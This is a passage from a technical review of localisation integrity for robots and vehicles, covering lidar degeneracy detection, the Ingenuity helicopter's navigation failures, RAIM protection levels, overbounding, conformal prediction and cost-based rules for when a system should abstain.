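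Hatleskog and Alexis calculate how much of the Hessian noise alone would produce, starting from the accuracy in the scanner's datasheet. They then estimate the probability that the real information in a direction $u$ is at least ten times the noise:

$$p_u = P(\hat{a}_u \ge 11\,\xi_u)$$

Here $\hat{a}_u$ is the measured information and $\xi_u$ is the part due to noise. The factor is 11 because the measured value includes signal as well as noise. In the corridor $\xi_u$ is about 1.2, so the measured value has to exceed about 13. Five returns from the door frame give 6.2, so $p_u$ is close to 0, while twenty give 21, so $p_u$ is close to 1. A scanner ten times as dense would both need and receive ten times as many returns from the frame.

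The software multiplies the correction in each direction by $p_u$, so the laser's influence fades gradually as a scene becomes less informative. In the mine, this method had an average position error of 4 cm, compared with 57 cm for the 2016 method and 18 cm and 78 cm for two later ones. In the bicycle tunnel, it recovered the tunnel's length of about 500 m. Hatleskog and Alexis set the method's parameters once for each type of robot and kept them when the site and the scanner's field of view changed.

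Only the mine had ground truth, so they judged drift in the other three places by looking at the maps. Their noise model also assumes that the errors of different returns are independent, the same assumption that made the laser filters tested by Rønning and colleagues so overconfident.

X-ICP, by Tuna and colleagues, takes the more direct approach of counting useful returns. For a direction of movement $v$, each return from a surface with normal $n$ scores $|n \cdot v|$, which ranges from 0 for a wall parallel to the movement to 1 for a wall perpendicular to it. X-ICP discards scores below 0.17, which come from surfaces within 10° of parallel, and adds up the rest. It also keeps a separate total of strong scores, which come from surfaces whose normals are within 45° of the direction.

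If the overall total reaches 250 or the strong total reaches 180, X-ICP uses the laser normally. Otherwise, if the overall total reaches 180 or the strong total reaches 35, it computes a limited correction from the most informative returns. Below both of these lower thresholds, it leaves the initial guess unchanged. In the empty corridor, the tilted normals score 0.035 each, so X-ICP doesn't count them. Five returns from a door frame would be too few for any correction, and forty would allow a limited one.

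In the mine, a legged robot using X-ICP walked 522 m and finished with a position error of 0.27 m. The final error was 6.37 m with the 2016 method and 24.17 m with a variant by Hinduja and colleagues that sets its threshold automatically. X-ICP's final error makes it look more accurate than it was over the whole walk, because the robot ended near its starting point, where it had mapped the surroundings before much error could build up. Its average error over the walk was 2.05 m, compared with 3.36 m for the 2016 method and 5.79 m for the variant. A robot with a 0.5 m error limit could not have relied on X-ICP's position estimate for much of the route.

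Tuna and colleagues overstate their case when they describe their detection as free of heuristics. They kept the totals of 250, 180 and 35 the same everywhere, but raised the cut-off for individual scores from 0.17 to 0.5 for the noisier 128-beam scanner.

The 2016 method's average error in this mine was 3.36 m in one paper and 0.57 m in the other. The software differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is the initial guess. Tuna and colleagues took it from the robot's leg movements, and the robot's feet kept slipping on the rocks. Hatleskog and Alexis took it from a camera and inertial sensors. When a system stops using its laser in some direction, its error in that direction depends on what it uses instead.

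*Informed, Constrained, Aligned* (2024) compares many ways of limiting the damage from degeneracy in the field. Every method that needs a detector uses the one from X-ICP, so the results can't show which detector is best.

Neural networks can avoid the need for hand-set thresholds. Tuna and colleagues describe one that learns from simulated scans to predict how well a scan determines each of the six quantities. According to *LP-ICP* (2025), it works only when a robot matches one scan with another. Matching a scan against a map is different because a door frame in the scan doesn't help if the map doesn't include it.

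### Turning, moving and the choice of origin

A single threshold for all six eigenvalues also mixes different units. When a robot turns by one degree, a wall 10 m away appears to move ten times as far as a wall 1 m away and can contribute a hundred times as much information about the turn. The effect of moving sideways by 1 cm doesn't depend on distance in this way. Tuna and colleagues therefore analyse rotation and translation separately.

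But testing rotation and translation separately can miss a combination of the two. Suppose a robot is in a round tunnel, one metre from its central axis. The robot's distances to the wall would change if it rolled on the spot or moved sideways, but they would stay the same if it swung around the central axis, which combines both movements. Hatleskog and Alexis warn about such cases and tested one by flying a drone in the cylindrical tank. All three methods they compared with their own drifted in rotation.

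Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Degenerate in Whose Frame?*, 2026) use a round tunnel to show a problem with the usual output, a list of which of the six movements are degenerate. Moving the origin one metre off the tunnel's axis changes the list, even though the tunnel, the robot and the data are the same. To fix the eigenvalues, they divide the information about a movement by the total amount that the movement would shift the scanned points. The result, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the shift that the laser can detect. In the flat corridor example, the fraction is about 0.1% for the empty walls, however many returns there are, and 0.6% with five returns from the door frame. The list of degenerate movements still depends on the origin, even with this correction to the eigenvalues.

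On real recordings, realistic distances between a sensor and the robot's centre rarely changed the labels. They changed the position corrections more often, in 44.5–69.5% of the scans depending on the recording, with a median difference of 0.7–4.0 mm and a maximum of 0.87 m. A few millimetres would be negligible for most robots, but the largest difference would have put the corridor robot past its limit.

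### Two places that look the same

All these tests examine the scan's fit only near the position the software has already found. A large eigenvalue means the fit gets worse quickly as the scan moves away from that position, but an equally good fit could still exist 2 m further on. Roboticists use the term *perceptual aliasing* for different places producing the same sensor data.

Suppose the corridor leads into a storage area with identical shelf posts every 2 m. After 40 m on wheel odometry, the robot's position has a standard error of 0.8 m and about a 21% chance of being more than 1 m out. If it is 1.1 m out, ICP will match the posts the robot detects to the wrong posts on the map, because those are nearer to their estimated positions, and will settle on a position 2 m from the true one. The posts have many surfaces facing along the aisle, so the eigenvalues will be as large as they would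 be at the correct position.

The innovation test would probably pass as well. The wrong post is 0.9 m from its expected position, which gives an NIS of about (0.9 / 0.8)² = 1.3, well below the 95% limit of 3.84. After the correction, the scan and map agree almost perfectly.

Some newer algorithms can certify that a match is the best one anywhere on the map. Tuna and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve perceptual aliasing, because two places that fit equally well are both the best match.

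A more useful check is to look for other good matches within the range that odometry allows. In the storage area, two standard errors either way gives a range of 3.2 m, which will often contain two possible positions. That is a reason not to rely on either one until the robot detects something distinctive, such as a numbered sign. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* recommends the same for road tunnels, where cameras and a vibration-sensing fibre-optic cable would track vehicles together. If the system can't determine which car a track belongs to, it should keep several hypotheses, widen its error bound or declare the service unavailable. Otherwise it could swap two cars' identities while both paths remained smooth and accurate.

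### Measurements that are false

An eigenvalue test doesn't check whether the readings are right either. The Hessian contains the positions and normals of the scanned surfaces, but not how far the scan differs from the map, so false readings from well-spread surfaces produce large eigenvalues just as true ones do.

Smoke can hide the walls from a camera, which leaves too little information, or it can reflect laser light and create false surfaces in the data. Eigenvalues might reveal the lack of features, but false surfaces could make the state appear better determined than it is.

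Satellite positioning has a similar problem when a vehicle leaves a tunnel. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* warns that the first fixes can have little noise but a large bias, which makes the vehicle's estimated position jump. The paper proposes accepting returning fixes only after several in a row agree with the predicted position and pass checks on the map, motion and timing. That should catch a jump, but a slow drift in the fixes could still pull the estimate along, as the faulty radio fixes did in the corridor.

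### Ingenuity's last flights

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had trouble with false information early in its mission and later crashed, most likely because of missing information. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed it for up to five test flights in 30 days, but it made 72 over almost three years, starting on 19 April 2021.

NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the pilot Håvard Grip, explains how Ingenuity navigated. The software estimated position, velocity and attitude by adding up readings from the helicopter's inertial unit. Errors build up in this sum, so a camera also photographed the ground 30 times a second. The software predicted where rocks and other features should appear in each image, then used the differences between their predicted and actual positions to correct its estimate.

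About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's Flight 6, in May 2021, the system lost one image, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. The software compared each image with a prediction for a different moment and corrected errors that did not exist. Ingenuity swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20°, but landed safely within about 5 m of its target. The designers had given its controls a large stability margin. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera in the last part of every descent, and the swinging stopped when it did. A count of visible features would probably not have revealed this fault, because the ground was visible and only the timing was wrong.

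Ingenuity could also abandon a flight. JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) describes a program called LAND_NOW, which landed the helicopter as soon as possible in any of a few dozen abnormal situations. On Flight 53, in July 2023, the camera dropped more images than the software could tolerate. LAND_NOW ended the flight after 74 of the planned 136 seconds, and Ingenuity later flew again.

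Ingenuity's designers built its camera system for flat, pebbly ground. By December 2023 the helicopter had reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples, and on Flight 70 it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had flown over, according to NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*. SpaceNews reports that its navigation was beginning to struggle on that flight, but no more than engineers had seen before. On Flight 71 the problem triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity hit the ground moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed it was designed for, but appeared undamaged.

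Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team get its bearings. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered for 4.5 seconds and began to descend 19 seconds after take-off. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about a second later the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds after take-off, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

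In the scenario the investigators think most likely, navigation errors led to a fast sideways touchdown on the slope of a ripple. The impact made the helicopter pitch and roll so suddenly that the spinning blades were overloaded, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. Vibration then tore off the rest of one blade, and the extra demand for power cut off communications.

The investigators had little telemetry and could not rule out other sequences of events. At a briefing reported by SpaceNews, Grip said that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have caused the blades to break just before touchdown. The evidence for poor navigation is stronger because the flight data recorded the loss of features and photographs showed signs of a hard sideways landing.

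A monitor could have used that same loss of features as a warning. The loss came when Ingenuity was still about 11 m up, roughly 12 seconds before touchdown. The problem was a lack of information, which a feature count or an eigenvalue test can detect.

It is much less clear what the helicopter should have done with the warning. LAND_NOW would have commanded a landing, but the helicopter was already landing. Landing also required a good estimate of horizontal velocity, which the camera could no longer supply. The emergency landing on Flight 71 had the same weakness.

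Ignoring the camera had helped on Flight 6, but here it would have left only the inertial unit. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so a 1° error in the software's tilt estimate would cause an error of about 0.065 m/s² in its estimate of horizontal acceleration. Over 12 seconds the velocity error would grow to almost 0.8 m/s, and the design limit for landing was about 0.5 m/s. An inertial landing could have worked only if the tilt estimate was accurate to about 0.6° and the velocity estimate was still accurate when the features disappeared. Climbing might have brought some rocks into view, but the velocity error would have kept growing during the climb.

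The team could have abstained more safely before take-off, since two flights had already shown that Ingenuity's navigation performed poorly over this sand. But they would have had to give up the hop, which they had planned in order to find out where the helicopter was.

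## How can a system bound an error that it cannot see?

A running system cannot measure its estimation error, but it can calculate a protection level, which the error should very rarely exceed. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the system may use the position for the task. If it is above, the system declares the position unavailable, even though the actual error may be small.

*Advanced RAIM* points out that a receiver can output a protection level without being given the alert limit. An aircraft with a vertical protection level of 25 m could fly an LPV-200 approach, where the limit is 35 m, but not a Category I approach, where it is 10–15 m.

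### A multiple of the standard deviation

The simplest protection level is

$$PL = k\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position error and $k$ depends on how much risk the task allows. If the errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, and $R$ is the allowed probability of exceeding the bound, then $k = Q^{-1}(R/2)$. Here $Q(z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian error is more than $z$ standard deviations above its average.

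For the corridor robot, $\sigma$ is 2% of the distance travelled and the alert limit is 0.5 m. The robot can therefore trust its wheel odometry for a distance of 0.5 / (0.02$k$) metres:

| Allowed risk per decision | $k$ | Trusted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 12.8 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.29 | 7.6 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.42 | 5.7 m |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 5.73 | 4.4 m |

The last risk is five million times smaller than the first, but the trusted distance is only about two-thirds shorter because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly.

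The table gives the risk each time the robot decides whether to use its position. Safety requirements usually limit the risk per hour or per operation, and converting that limit to a risk per decision depends on how long an error lasts. Suppose the requirement is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the robot checks its position ten times a second. Odometry errors build up gradually, so neighbouring checks have nearly the same error, and it makes more sense to count trips than checks. At 20 trips an hour, the allowed risk per trip is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the trusted distance is 4.0 m. If the error at each check were independent, the risk per check would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which gives $k$ = 7.3 and a trusted distance of 3.4 m.

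### When the tails are heavier than a bell curve

Suppose that the corridor floor is wet on one trip in 1,000, and that this raises the odometry's standard error from 2% to 10%. Over all trips, the standard error rises only from 2% to 2.02%, which an ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect. But after 4.4 m, the position estimate would be off by more than 0.5 m on about a quarter of the wet trips, or about one trip in 4,000 overall, when the target was one in 100 million.

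Aviation deals with such tails by *overbounding*, which replaces the real error distribution with a wider one that is easier to calculate with. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) defines the Gaussian overbound as the smallest standard deviation $\delta$ for which

$$\Phi(x/\delta) \ge G(x) \text{ for } x < 0, \qquad \Phi(x/\delta) \le G(x) \text{ for } x \ge 0$$

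$G(x)$ is the real probability that the error is at most $x$, and $\Phi$ is the same probability for a standard normal distribution. Under the two conditions, the Gaussian has at least as much probability beyond any point in either tail as the real distribution does.

With the wet floor, a complete overbound needs a standard error of 10%, because nearly all the largest errors come from wet trips. A standard error of 7.7% is enough if the bound only has to hold down to a risk of 10⁻⁸. The robot's trusted distance then falls from 4.4 m to 1.1 m on every trip, including the 999 in 1,000 when the floor is dry. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) describes the same problem in satellite navigation, where a Gaussian overbound needs a large standard deviation to cover heavy tails. Researchers have therefore proposed other shapes, such as a narrow core with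 flared tails.

Gaussian overbounds remain popular because they are easy to combine. A satellite receiver's position error is a weighted sum of the errors in its distance measurements, and a sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian. Valid overbounds on the individual errors combine into a valid bound on position if the real errors are symmetric with a single peak. Later versions relax that condition but need extra parameters.

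The formula $PL = k\sigma$ does not by itself guarantee that the protection level bounds the error. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* notes that the aviation receiver standard defines the vertical protection level as a multiple of a standard deviation without mentioning overbounding or the shape of the real error distribution. Whoever supplies the standard deviation must make sure it is large enough.

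### Allowing for a faulty satellite

Overbounding works for ordinary noise, but a broken satellite clock can produce an error of almost any size. A distribution wide enough to include such faults would make the bounds too large to be useful, as *Advanced RAIM* explains. Aviation therefore handles faults separately, with *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), in which a receiver checks its satellite measurements against each other.

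A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and clock error, so any additional satellites provide a check. Current RAIM assumes at most one satellite is faulty and supports only horizontal guidance. Advanced RAIM uses several satellite constellations, such as GPS and Galileo, allows for multiple faults, and is intended to support vertical guidance too. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) describes the main attraction of Advanced RAIM as worldwide vertical guidance with less investment in ground equipment than existing augmentation systems need.

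The receiver starts with a list of *fault hypotheses*, such as "satellite 7 is faulty", each with a probability $p_k$. It calculates its position from all the satellites, then recalculates it for each hypothesis without the suspect measurements. If satellite 7 is the only faulty one, the position calculated without it is unaffected by the fault. For each hypothesis, the distance between the original and recalculated positions is the *solution separation*.

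The receiver compares each separation with a threshold

$$T_k = \sigma_{ss,k}\,Q^{-1}\!\left(\frac{P_{fa}}{2K}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{ss,k}$ is the separation's standard deviation when nothing is wrong, $P_{fa}$ is the allowed false-alarm probability and $K$ is the number of hypotheses. If every separation is within its threshold, the protection level is the value of $PL$ that solves

$$2Q\!\left(\frac{PL}{\sigma_0}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,Q\!\left(\frac{PL - T_k}{\sigma_k}\right) = R$$

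Here $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of the full solution and of the solution without the suspect measurements. The first term is the risk from ordinary noise, and the others are the risk from faults that pass the test. Such a fault can leave the full solution as far as $T_k$ from the solution without the suspect measurements, so only $PL - T_k$ remains to cover the noise in the latter.

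The corridor robot could do the same with radio beacons. Suppose each beacon measures the robot's position along the corridor with an independent standard deviation of 10 cm and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty. The allowed risk is 10⁻⁸ and the allowed false-alarm probability is 10⁻⁵. With four beacons, the average of all four measurements has a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the average of any three has a standard deviation of 5.8 cm. The separation between these two averages has a standard deviation of 2.9 cm, which gives a threshold of 13.6 cm and a protection level of 34 cm.

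| Beacons | $k\sigma$, ignoring faults | Protection level covering one faulty beacon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 m | 0.65 m |
| 3 | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
| 4 | 0.29 m | 0.34 m |

With two beacons, the simple formula would let the robot use its position estimate, even though an undetected fault could push the error past the 0.5 m limit too often. A third beacon brings the full bound below that limit.

If a separation exceeds its threshold, the protection level becomes infinite. The receiver can then look for a smaller set of measurements that agree, but it must divide its risk budget among all the exclusions it might make.

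### The faults that the budget leaves out

The beacon calculation does not check for two faulty beacons at once. If faults are independent, the chance of two among four beacons is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the calculation subtracts that from the budget instead. Advanced RAIM does this on a larger scale. With 20 satellites from two constellations, there are 22 possible single faults, one for each satellite and one for each whole constellation, and more than four million combinations of them. The receiver adds hypotheses, starting with single faults, until the combinations left out use only a small, fixed share of the budget.

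A shared cause can defeat this reasoning, as with the two odometers on a slippery floor. *Advanced RAIM* uses the term *wide fault* for errors across one constellation that agree with each other and can shift the calculated position by any amount. Russia's GLONASS has had two known wide faults, including one in which some satellites used a different clock reference from the rest. A receiver can catch a wide fault by comparing constellations, and in aviation, a fault across several constellations is considered unlikely enough to ignore.

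The bound also depends on the fault probabilities, which each constellation's operator, or a body close to it, would supply. According to *Advanced RAIM*, past performance alone cannot prove that these probabilities are low enough, so operators would also have to publish commitments on how often faults start and how quickly they will remove them.

### Targets for road vehicles

Reid, Houts and colleagues set the most widely used targets for self-driving cars in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They wanted driving to be about as safe per mile as commercial aviation, which meant reducing deaths roughly a hundredfold, so they set a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per vehicle mile.

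Reid and colleagues assumed that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, so the vehicle could be allowed 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. They gave half of that to mechanical and electrical parts and half to the automated driver. They gave localisation a tenth of the automated driver's share, or 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, because its errors spread to planning and control. At 10 to 85 miles per hour, this comes to between 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and they chose 10⁻⁸. The split is a design choice, and they expect the assumption about fatal crashes to be right only to within a factor of ten.

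The alert limits come from the shape of the road. A car 2.1 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m motorway lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side. Curves reduce this to 0.72 m, and allowing for errors in the car's orientation leaves 0.57 m. On local streets, with narrower lanes and sharper bends, the limit is 0.29 m both sideways and lengthways.

Reid and colleagues also give 95th-percentile accuracy targets of 0.20 m sideways on motorways and 0.10 m on local streets. These are the alert limits multiplied by 1.96/5.73, so they assume Gaussian errors out to a probability of 10⁻⁸. A car with heavier-tailed errors could meet the 0.10 m target and still exceed its alert limit far too often. Using 5.73 also means treating a whole hour of driving as a single decision.

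Driver assistance can tolerate larger errors. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) gives a sideways error limit of 1.77 m for identifying a motorway lane.

*Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, a 2026 survey by Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, still cites the 2019 paper for a limit of 0.72 m and a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for a mid-size car on a motorway. It lists an accuracy of 0.2 m at the 95th percentile, an alert limit of 0.4 m and a time to alert of one second for locating pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. If the errors were Gaussian, a system that only just met the accuracy figure would exceed the alert limit about once in 11,000 measurements. The survey also reports that Release 18 of the 3GPP mobile-network standards includes an integrity framework for cellular positioning.

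### Cameras and laser scanners

Each satellite transmits a known code, so a receiver can tell which satellite a measurement came from and can list the ways it might be wrong. Walls, kerbs and lamp posts carry no such code. *Towards Navigation Safety for Autonomous Cars* (Inside GNSS, about 2017) explains that a car using a laser scanner has to pick out landmarks and match them to a map, and that wrong matches are common. In some cases it analysed, the risk from wrong matches far exceeded the risk from ordinary noise, which is all the covariance describes. It also found that extra landmarks could reduce the effect of noise while making wrong matches more likely, whereas each extra beacon in the beacon example tightened the bound.

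Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapted RAIM to a camera on a landing aircraft. A neural network finds points such as the runway's corners in the image, and the software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The protection level is

$$PL_j = \Big(\max_S\, \bar g_{S,j}\Big)\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_j$$

for each direction or angle $j$. The second term covers ordinary noise. In the first, $\bar\lambda$ measures how large a fault can be, in terms of the disagreement it causes between points, before the test becomes likely enough to catch it. The slope $\bar g_{S,j}$ converts that disagreement into an error in $j$ for the worst possible fault in a set of points $S$.

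In simulation, with four runway corners and one pixel of noise, the protection level along the approach exceeded 700 m at 2 km. It was below 140 m when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. At 1 km, using 30 points instead of four reduced the protection level from over 400 m to below 26 m.

These bounds depend on an assumed fault rate. Satellite operators have years of monitoring data, but Bruvik and colleagues had no comparable record for the neural network, so they assumed that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Yet one of the faults they describe is a misidentified runway edge, which could displace both corners on that edge. With four corners, the method can monitor only one faulty point at a time. If one fault in ten came with a second faulty corner, the probability of a double fault would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the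 simulation's total risk budget of 10⁻⁵.

The uncertainty of a camera measurement can also be hard to quantify. Mohanty, Gupta and Gao (2021), in *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion*, point out that repeated features can give the distribution of a camera's position errors several peaks instead of a single bell curve. They kept many candidate positions and gave less weight to images that were inconsistent with the satellite measurements. Their position errors stayed below 11 m, but that is still many times the alert limit for a car keeping to its lane.

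Satellite positioning gets harder in cities, where buildings can block or reflect several signals at once. The method in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* combines satellite and inertial measurements over a 15-second window. It covers faults in single satellites, whole constellations and pairs of these, but only in the newest distance measurements. If a satellite has been faulty for several seconds, its earlier faulty measurements remain in the estimate.

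In two road tests, the error never exceeded a valid protection level, though it once reached 96% of it. A bound calculated from the covariance alone had no discernible margin on the same data. The paper treats the tests as consistency checks rather than as proof that the system meets its risk budget, because consecutive errors were strongly correlated. If errors typically lasted two minutes, for example, an hour of data would contain only about 30 independent errors, however many positions the receiver calculated.

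### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets a bound from measured errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or requiring a list of possible faults. This makes it attractive for neural networks, whose errors are hard to model. Bruvik and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Yang and Pavone that uses conformal prediction to draw a region around each point a network finds in an image. The method then uses these regions to calculate a region of possible positions and orientations.

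Engineers first collect *calibration data*, for which they know the true answer, and give each case a score. One useful score is the error divided by the uncertainty the system reported:

$$s_i = \frac{|x_i - \hat{x}_i|}{\hat\sigma_i}$$

They sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and choose $\hat q$, the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up. The bound for a new case is $\hat q\,\hat\sigma$, which has the same form as $k\sigma$, except that the multiplier comes from data.

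Suppose engineers drive the corridor robot to the 12 m mark 199 times and each time compute a score, the robot's measured error divided by its reported standard deviation. For $\alpha$ = 5%, they take the 190th smallest score. If that score is 2.0, they multiply the robot's reported standard deviation of 0.24 m by 2.0 to get a bound of 0.48 m, and the robot may use its position at that mark. For the laser filter Fast-LIO2, whose reported standard deviation was about 75 times too small on easy recordings, the multiplier would be roughly 150.

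The guarantee is

$$\Pr(|x_{\text{new}} - \hat{x}_{\text{new}}| \le \hat q\,\hat\sigma_{\text{new}}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so it has a 190 in 200 chance of being among the lowest 190, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

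If workers polish the floor after calibration, the new trips are no longer exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee doesn't apply. Video frames from a single drive are a poor substitute for separate drives because they share the same lighting, floor and calibration errors, so even ten thousand frames provide little evidence about the next day's drive.

Even when the data are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over all trips. If 7% of trips were on a wet floor, the bound could hold on 99% of dry trips and only 42% of wet ones.

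The smaller the allowed risk, the more calibration data a bound needs. A finite bound at 5% risk needs at least 19 calibration cases, but one at 10⁻⁸ needs about 100 million. Collecting that many at one trip a minute would take 190 years.

### Comparing the two bounds

| | Protection level | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the bound | Error distribution, fault list and fault probabilities | Ranked errors from calibration data |
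| Practical failure probability | 1 in 10 million or lower | Usually 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Faults | Covers the listed ones, even if they are very rare | Covers faults only as part of the overall average |
| Main way to fail | Tails too thin, or a fault missing or too common | New conditions differ from calibration |

Protection levels and conformal bounds both limit how often the error exceeds the bound across all cases, including those in which the system abstains. Suppose a robot's 5% conformal bound falls below the alert limit on only one trip in ten, and the robot uses its position only on those trips. The guarantee allows failures on up to 5% of all trips. In the worst case, all of them would occur when the robot used its position, and half of those trips would be failures. A protection level has the same weakness, but at a risk of 10⁻⁸ it would rarely matter.

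A protection level can reach such low risks without 100 million trials because it multiplies two larger probabilities. In the four-beacon example, the chance that some beacon is faulty is 4 in 100,000, and the chance that such a fault passes the test and pushes the error past the bound is about 2 in 10,000. The product is just under 10⁻⁸. Engineers could test the first figure directly, because about 75,000 independent checks without a fault would show, with 95% confidence, that the combined rate is no higher. The second figure comes from the Gaussian model and the assumption that the beacons do not fail together. For a camera, engineers could measure a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 independent images, but they would still need evidence that its points do not go wrong together.

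## When is abstaining safer than acting on a doubtful estimate?

When a trust monitor flags an estimate as doubtful, the system has to weigh the harm from using the estimate against the harm from refusing it. The usual argument for abstaining is that an unnoticed error can keep growing without limit, while the harm from stopping is often known and limited.

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the marine electronics association. The NTSB traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, which had separated about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and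 heading, and the autopilot had followed those positions without correcting for wind or current. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The autopilot could have abstained with little disruption because the ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that worked reasonably well in those waters. If the autopilot had rejected the dead-reckoned positions and sounded an alarm, the officers could have navigated by Loran-C.

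### Comparing the costs

The standard rule, which comes from pattern recognition, is that a system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a system should decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain the rule in terms of expected loss in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

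To apply this to a vehicle, let $p$ be the probability that acting on the estimate leads to a harmful error, $C_e$ the cost of that error and $C_r$ the cost of abstaining. If acting rightly costs nothing, the expected cost of acting is $p\,C_e$. The vehicle should therefore act only if

$$p\,C_e < C_r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

Suppose that a wrong action costs 10,000, and that any position error over 0.5 m would cause the corridor robot to take one:

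| What abstaining involves | Cost of abstaining | Act only if $p$ is below | Distance the corridor robot could trust its odometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop in an empty corridor | 10 | 0.001 | 7.6 m |
| A stop in live traffic | 1,000 | 0.1 | 15.2 m |
| Loss of the vehicle | 10,000 | 1 | All 40 m |

If abstaining means losing the vehicle, the system should never abstain, because acting on an estimate that is 99% likely to be wrong still leaves a 1% chance of survival.

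A correct action can also have a cost, such as energy and wear. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) includes this as a third cost, $C_c$, which changes the threshold to $(C_r - C_c)/(C_e - C_c)$. If this cost is 4 for each successful trip, and stopping avoids it, the threshold for the empty corridor falls from 0.001 to 0.0006.

The harm from abstaining and the harm from acting on a bad estimate can be hard to express in the same units, for example when one is a delay and the other is an injury. Franc and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require engineers to put a value on the harm from abstaining. Engineers instead cap the average risk over the cases in which the system acts, then maximise its *coverage*, the share of cases in which it acts. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy still uses a threshold on the risk of each case,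 but this threshold can be well above the cap.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips. The chance of a harmful error is 1 in 10,000 on 900 of them, 1 in 100 on 90, and 3 in 10 on the last 10. If the average error rate on the trips it acts on is capped at 1 in 1,000, the robot may act on all but the last 10, because it would make an expected 0.99 errors in 990 trips. The 900 safe trips lower the average enough to allow 90 trips that are each ten times riskier than the cap. With the empty-corridor costs, the expected total cost is 10,000. Chow's rule would also stop the robot on those 90 trips, which reduces the expected total to 1,900.

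### Stopping is also an action

A program that declines to label a photograph can leave it for a person, but a moving vehicle must still act. Even stopping can cause an accident, for example when a robotaxi halts in a traffic lane.

Chow's rule can include this risk in the loss assigned to abstaining. If a stop causes a delay with a loss of 10 and has a 2% chance of causing a collision with a loss of 10,000, its expected loss is 210. The threshold for stopping rises from 0.001 to 0.021, so the vehicle should keep going in many cases where it would otherwise stop. If it has several fallbacks, the threshold depends on the one with the lowest expected loss among those available at that moment.

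The objection is harder to answer when the fallback depends on the same doubtful estimate, as Ingenuity's emergency landing did. A fixed penalty for landing immediately would have been too low in the situations that triggered a landing.

### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule also assumes that the error probability $p$ is known, but an overconfident estimator can underestimate it, especially during unexpected disturbances. Lanegger and colleagues note that drones inspecting bridges or wind turbines fly so close to them that even a small error can destroy the drone. The estimate of $p$ can therefore be least reliable when an error would do the most damage.

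The harm from a wrong probability depends on the threshold for stopping. Suppose the corridor robot reports a standard deviation of 15 cm when the true figure is 30 cm. It calculates a 0.09% chance of being more than 0.5 m out, but the real chance is 9.6%. With a threshold of 0.1%, it drives on at an expected loss of about 960, when stopping would have meant a loss of 10. With a threshold of 10%, it would drive on whichever probability it used.

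*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether $p$ is above or below the threshold. A robot with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 doesn't have to distinguish a $p$ of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million. This makes small errors in $p$ less harmful, but an estimator as overconfident as Fast-LIO2 could easily put $p$ on the wrong side of the threshold.

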